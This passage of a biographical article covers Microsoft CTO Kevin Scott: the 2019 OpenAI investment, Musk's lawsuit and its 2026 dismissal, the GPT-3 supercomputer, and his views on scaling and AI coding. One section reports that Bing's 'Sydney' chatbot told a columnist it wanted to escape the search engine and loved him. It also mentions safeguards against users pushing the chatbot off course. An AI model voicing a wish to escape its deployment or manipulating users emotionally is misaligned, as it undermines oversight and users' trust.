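One weakness in the argument was that a demanding customer can show a company what to build, but the company still has to build it. Scott himself had written in his email that Microsoft had struggled with a model whose design was public, and Nadella's remark about the infrastructure staff suggests that he knew this. The argument also didn't show that Microsoft had to own part of OpenAI, since it could have sold OpenAI computing power on better terms. Ownership made more sense as a way to secure the technology and keep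 OpenAI from going elsewhere, as it had already done once.

### What the $1 billion bought

The board approved the investment, and the two companies announced it on 22 July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the money went to OpenAI LP, the capped-profit entity. OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the companies would develop supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results. Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion dollars.

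The deal puzzled some observers. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Fortune (2019) that Microsoft already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world. According to Scott, though, Microsoft had plenty of good researchers but lacked the means to train models at Google's scale. Microsoft was also likely to get some of the cash back as payments for Azure.

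Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure would bring in far more than the capped return on Microsoft's investment. On 14 July she wrote to Nadella, Scott and others that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". KTVU reported that Scott testified Microsoft had invested without expecting profits. He may have meant profits from the stake itself, because the company did hope to make money from the partnership.

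Microsoft also gained more control than the public announcement suggested. OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. But major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed the approval of the outside investors, whose votes depended on how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so it could block any such decision. If that percentage counts the whole $1 billion, the other investors had together contributed about $176 million, well short of the $500 million Altman had talked about at dinner.

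Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### The 2018 email in court

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use the money for its original purpose, and that its leaders had broken this trust to enrich themselves. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of aiding and abetting the breach.

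Scott's March 2018 email mattered most to the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyers read it as proof that the company knew OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission and invested billions anyway. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Steven Molo said in his closing argument that the $13 billion Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023 had enabled Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves.

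Scott gave his own explanation on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, not raising larger questions about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google at the time, OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he worried the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was Hoffman, not Musk. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told*, summarises the testimony slightly differently, saying that Scott proposed the investment to stay competitive, despite initial concerns about whether the donors had agreed.

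This explanation fits the first sentence of the email better than the second. When Scott wondered whether the donors knew about the plan, he may well have been asking if it could go ahead. But in the second sentence he used the word "ideologically" and described how building a closed business on an open effort conflicted with the purpose of the donations. He also wrote "donors", in the plural, though he may still have meant Hoffman.

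Musk's reading also has a weakness. Scott's question in March 2018 may show that he suspected a problem, but not that he knew of a breach when the investment closed sixteen months later. In between, he had learned that at least one large donor was putting his own money into the new entity. The real disagreement between the two sides was over whether that settled the question or whether Microsoft should also have asked the other donors.

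Scott had testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. In a short cross-examination, Musk's lawyer showed him an earlier message from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, who had written that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. The message does not strictly contradict his testimony, since a laboratory can publish its research without releasing its software as open source. But Scott had himself called OpenAI an "open effort", so he evidently had some idea that openness was part of its purpose.

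The lawyer also asked whether Microsoft had checked the deal for compliance with nonprofit law. Scott said he didn't know, because others had handled the legal work. That is believable for a chief technology officer, but it didn't clearly answer his own question from 2018. Michael Wetter, who worked on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company's usual checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Microsoft also maintained that it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights.

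### A verdict on time limits

On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. The jurors decided only the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. His lawyers said the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit entity dated from 2019. The jurors agreed with OpenAI and found for Microsoft on the same ground. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely.

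William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called this decision substantive rather than technical, saying it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury did decide a factual dispute about timing, but it made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken a trust, so it did not need to decide what Microsoft knew. The judge had also told the jurors that clearing OpenAI would clear Microsoft. The jury therefore neither accepted nor rejected Scott's explanation of his email.

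Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality". Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would find an appeal difficult, and The Decoder (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the verdict. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal that July, but it came from Musk's company xAI in a separate trade-secrets case.

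## Building Microsoft's AI effort and speaking for it, 2019 to 2026

### A supercomputer for OpenAI

In May 2020, Scott unveiled the supercomputer behind GPT-3 at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. Only OpenAI could use the machine, which Microsoft described as a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft itself ranked it among the world's top five publicly disclosed supercomputers, but gave no benchmark score in the announcement.

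Very large models need such a machine because they do not fit on one chip. Microsoft's biggest language model at the time, one of its Turing family, had 17 billion parameters, which fill 34 gigabytes at two bytes each. The V100, the Nvidia chip then commonly used for this work, had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, and training a model takes several times more memory than storing it. Engineers therefore divide a model's layers among many machines. They also run several copies of the model on different batches of data and average the copies from time to time. Both methods send heavy traffic between the chips, which is why the network matters so much. Using so many chips also makes a job fragile. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, a job using all 10,000 would lose one about every four and a half hours.

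Scott compared the project to Formula 1, where car makers develop technology that later reaches ordinary cars. This was a public version of his argument to the board. One of his better examples came from Microsoft rather than OpenAI. At the same conference, Microsoft released a new version of DeepSpeed, its free software for training large models, which it said could train models more than 15 times larger on the same hardware. Microsoft had developed these tools to train its own models. The Turing model was 50 times the size of BERT-large, which the company had struggled with, and it appeared less than a year after Scott's worried email to Nadella. Microsoft's own researchers had improved quickly, though GPT-3, which OpenAI described later that month, was ten times larger than the Turing model.

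Albergotti credits Scott with directing the supercomputer's construction. Scott told him that progress in training OpenAI's models sometimes seemed to slow or stop, and that there were always people who considered the project technically flawed or "a dumb allocation of capital". Scott said he had seen such cycles before and thought caution was exactly the wrong response at those moments.

### Dividing the chips

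Scott's second task was to stop Microsoft from spreading its computing power too thinly. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that the company had long spent plenty on AI, but on too many separate projects, perhaps to avoid hurting the feelings of smart people. He reorganised some of this work in 2018, before the OpenAI deal. His reasoning was partly arithmetic. If a company funds ten projects equally, and each needs ten times as much computing for its next model, the old budget covers only one of them.

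Even so, teams kept asking for "giant pools of GPUs" to build specialised models when they decided that the best available model was too expensive or unreliable for their product. Scott thought this was usually a mistake, because the next general model would be cheaper and more reliable. He wanted teams to design their products so that they could swap in the new model when it arrived.

In *The executive trying to make Microsoft smarter about AI*, a Wall Street Journal profile from that September, Dotan (2023) called it unconventional to put billions into an unproven start-up instead of relying solely on in-house teams. Dotan reported that this "OpenAI-or-bust" strategy upset some staff, whose AI projects were pushed aside and whose resources were cut. On 27 September, Scott said on stage at the Code Conference that demand for GPUs had far exceeded what the whole industry could produce, and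 that supply was "still tight" but improving every week (Newsio, 2023).

ChatGPT's success made Scott's choice of OpenAI look right, but it left Microsoft dependent on a partner. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, told Axios that his new team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, those as capable as the world's best (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Concentrating on OpenAI probably contributed to that delay, as did the OpenAI contract, which had restricted Microsoft's own work on AGI until the two companies renegotiated it that autumn.

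### Titles and remit

Microsoft's 2020 page about Scott's book, *Reprogramming the American Dream*, listed him as executive vice president and chief technology officer. By that November he was executive vice president of technology and research as well as chief technology officer, according to the trade magazine Verdict (2020), and MIT Technology Review gave the same title when it listed him as a conference speaker in 2021. By 2024 he was executive vice president of AI, the title Quartz used when his 2019 email became public.

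Microsoft hired Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in March 2024 to lead a large organisation running Copilot, its AI assistant, and its other consumer AI products. Nadella told staff that Scott would keep both his titles and remain responsible for overall AI strategy, including system architecture, partnerships and coordination across the company.

Scott's role shrank further in January 2025, when Nadella created a division called CoreAI under Jay Parikh, a former head of engineering at Facebook, and moved several teams there from Scott's office, including the AI supercomputer team. In 2026 Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot, Microsoft's main AI product, under Jacob Andreou and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman named five people to lead Copilot, and Scott was not one of them. He was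 also absent from the promotions and new reporting lines in CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives*. Microsoft has not publicly withdrawn the strategic role Nadella gave Scott in 2024, but it is hard to tell from outside how much authority it still carries.

In June 2026 Microsoft's official biography listed Scott only as chief technology officer, which does not necessarily mean he was no longer executive vice president of AI. Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024), a transcript on its investor site, also listed him only as "CTO" in September 2024, and a site that published a talk he gave in June 2026 still called him executive vice president of AI. The latest firm evidence that he was chief technology officer is also from June 2026. No announcement of a successor is known, so he very probably still holds the post in December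 2026.

### AI for places like Gladys

Scott set out his views on AI and work in *Reprogramming the American Dream*, which he wrote with Greg Shaw and published in April 2020. J.D. Vance, then best known for his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* and later U.S. vice president, wrote the foreword. According to WAMU, Scott complained in the book that nobody was telling a realistic story about AI, "neither utopian nor dystopian". He accepted that many people in towns like Gladys had lost work to technology and had reason to distrust it. But he argued that AI could bring prosperity to such places, and that its overall effect on jobs would be positive.

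Much of his case depends on AI becoming what he calls a platform, a general technology that other people can use to build their own products. Earlier systems, such as his click predictor at Google, needed new data and new specialists for every use. A large language model can do many jobs, so its owner can spread the cost over many customers. On this reasoning, a small manufacturer in Gladys could rent a capable model without hiring anyone with a doctorate.

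But Gladys could lose more jobs even if the country gains jobs overall, just as it declined while the American economy kept growing. Cheap access to a model may help a local business survive, but it may help a competitor elsewhere just as much, and both would be paying a company like Microsoft. When Scott introduced tools for building AI assistants in May 2023, he told Albergotti that "platform builders are pretty miserable" at predicting what people will do with their technology. If he is right, the forecast about jobs is also less certain.

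Scott answered the fear that AI would replace workers by telling Sequoia Capital that Microsoft chose the name Copilot to encourage its staff to build technology that was "assistive, not substitutive". The name may influence what Microsoft's designers make, but customers decide how many people to employ. If an assistant lets two people do the work of three, an employer can take on more work or cut a job. The products have also changed since Microsoft chose the name. Nadella's 2026 memo to staff described a move from answering questions and suggesting code to "executing multi-step tasks", with points where the user keeps control.

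### Bing, regulation and extinction

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for more than two hours. It told him its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine and it loved him. Roose (2023) reported in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that Scott described the exchange as "part of the learning process" before a wider release. The venture capitalist Mike Volpi, a friend of Scott's, told Albergotti that Scott's private reaction was "ok, bad. We can fix it in a week."

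Scott had a point, since Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot well beyond ordinary use, and Microsoft had limited the first release because it knew that people might misuse the technology. But Fortune (2023) found that Sydney had been rattling users before the new Bing launched, in some cases by months, so Microsoft could have learned from those complaints before the release. By May, Albergotti found that Scott was thinking less about making models bigger and more about controlling them. He was working on safeguards against malicious software in plugins, which connect a chatbot to other services, and on layers of hidden instructions to stop users from pushing Bing's chatbot off course.

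That month Scott also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him as "CTO, Microsoft", next to his colleague Eric Horvitz. The organisation released it on 30 May, a week after Scott had told developers at Build to fill the world with AI assistants. The two positions are consistent if he believed that the benefits were large and the danger manageable. But the statement committed its signatories to nothing, so signing it did not require Microsoft to slow down. CIO Dive noted at the time that large companies' share prices were rising after they announced AI projects.

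"You absolutely need regulation," Scott told Albergotti, adding that existing rules would apply to many products. A medical assistant, for instance, would have to comply with health privacy and drug laws. Such laws govern particular uses of AI, so they would do little about the danger described in the statement he signed, which could come from a very capable model regardless of its intended use.

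### Whether larger models keep paying off

In 2024 Scott told Sequoia Capital that, "despite what other people think", the industry had not reached diminishing returns from building larger models. Some investors suspected at the time that larger models were no longer worth their cost. Scott said outsiders could easily get the wrong impression because a new supercomputer and the model trained on it take years to build, so they see a new data point only every couple of years and nothing seems to happen in between.

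Scott's confidence came largely from OpenAI's record. Before the 2019 investment, OpenAI had shown him forecasts of how its models would improve with scale, and experiments that supported them. He saw the first $1 billion as the price of testing the next forecast. He said GPT-3 and GPT-4 both turned out as predicted.

Scott's claim about diminishing returns is wrong if taken literally. In January 2020, OpenAI's researchers published measurements of how prediction error falls as computing power grows. Error was proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the computing power multiplies error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Another 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. Scott's claim makes more sense if it is about usefulness. A small drop in error may allow a model that wrote broken code to write working code, and that can be worth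 far more than the extra computing. No formula guarantees this, however, and two successful forecasts are only limited evidence for it.

Models have improved greatly since he spoke. In June 2026 he said that none of what he was then building with AI coding tools had been possible the previous November. Larger models explain only part of this improvement, though. Scott attributes much of the progress in coding to better feedback during training.

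Microsoft also profits when customers believe in scale, because it rents out the computers. According to GeekWire, the agreement of autumn 2025 gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI and committed OpenAI to spending $250 billion on Azure. Scott was open about this conflict of interest. When the interviewers asked about demand for computing, he wondered how many equally capable frontier models the world needed, but said somebody else should ask because he had "all kinds of bias". Although Microsoft was among the biggest spenders on infrastructure, he also warned that speculative spending on it would probably end as earlier booms had.

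### Who writes the code

In April 2025 Scott predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within five years. According to Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says*, he did not expect this to replace software engineers. He said they would describe what they wanted and direct the AI, and that "authorship is still going to be human". He also said that limited memory held back the AI systems of the time.

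The five-year forecast proved far too cautious at the companies that make the models. Nine months later Boris Cherny, who runs the Claude Code programming tool at the AI developer Anthropic, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. Fortune (2026) reported that he put AI's share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%".

Cherny and Scott both work for companies that sell such tools. Willison (2025), in a short blog post titled *Armin Ronacher*, wrote that claims of 90% had mostly come from people with something to sell, but that more credible sources had begun to make them. He cited Ronacher, the creator of the widely used web software Flask, who said AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company. Ronacher also warned that this way of working makes it easy to produce systems that seem to work but that nobody fully understands. This is a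 problem for Scott's idea of human authorship, because engineers who approve code they don't understand are its authors mainly in the sense that they take the blame for it.

Scott explained why coding had advanced so fast in a talk in San Francisco on 1 June 2026, *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality* (2026). He recalled that Altman had called him some years earlier to say that GPT could write code, although it worked only 35% of the time. The models then improved through repeated feedback:

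1. A model writes some code, and ordinary programming tools check whether it is well formed and compiles.
2. Models write tests to see whether the code does what the user asked.
3. Expert programmers show the model which of several versions they prefer.
4. Developers use the product, and their reactions help to train the next version.

The first two steps are fast and largely automatic, and few other fields have anything similar. Scott contrasted this with particle physics, where a model can suggest an experiment, but specialists have to set it up on expensive equipment that is already overbooked. The results then mostly reach the next model through published papers. He therefore expected slower progress there unless researchers could build accurate simulators.

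### Capability and use

For several years Scott has said that AI models can do more than people use them for, a gap he calls the "capability overhang". At an earlier Build conference, he talked with Every about how to close it. In February 2026 he spoke at a Cisco event on the theme that systems, more than models, determine what is possible, according to *Systems & AI* (2026).

He made this argument most fully in his June talk. Microsoft has about 100,000 developers, he said, and even there the new coding tools were spreading more slowly than he had hoped. Some companies work under strict regulation, and others have old systems that an AI agent cannot reach. Speeding up one step often just exposes the next slow one. Experienced people, himself included, also want proof before they change how they work. None of these problems would disappear "just as a function of scaling up an AI model".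 His 2024 remarks were about what models can do, so this does not contradict them, but it does make scale a smaller part of his account.

The argument is convenient for Microsoft. If customers are slow because of their old systems and habits, Microsoft has less to explain about its products, and it can sell help with the old systems too. At the Musk trial, Wetter also testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by the end of June 2026. Direct revenue from the partnership had reached about $9.5 billion by March 2025. A broader count by the news site The Information put OpenAI-related revenue at more than $30 billion from 2023 to 2025. The dates differ, but by either count Microsoft had spent far more than it had earned.

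Scott put only part of the blame on customers. He also warned developers that AI makes it easy to confuse activity with value, and used himself as the example. On a flight back from Japan, he had used AI to build an app that turned his messages to his teenage children into memes. He made 65 sets of code changes and said the result was worthless except for the fun of making it.

Finally, he said that some regulated work would always need human oversight and that full autonomy there was "a little bit of a pipe dream". In other work, people would not hand over whole tasks until they could trust the software to do them correctly and in line with their interests and values. He said that passing a set of tests would no longer be enough, but did not say what would be.
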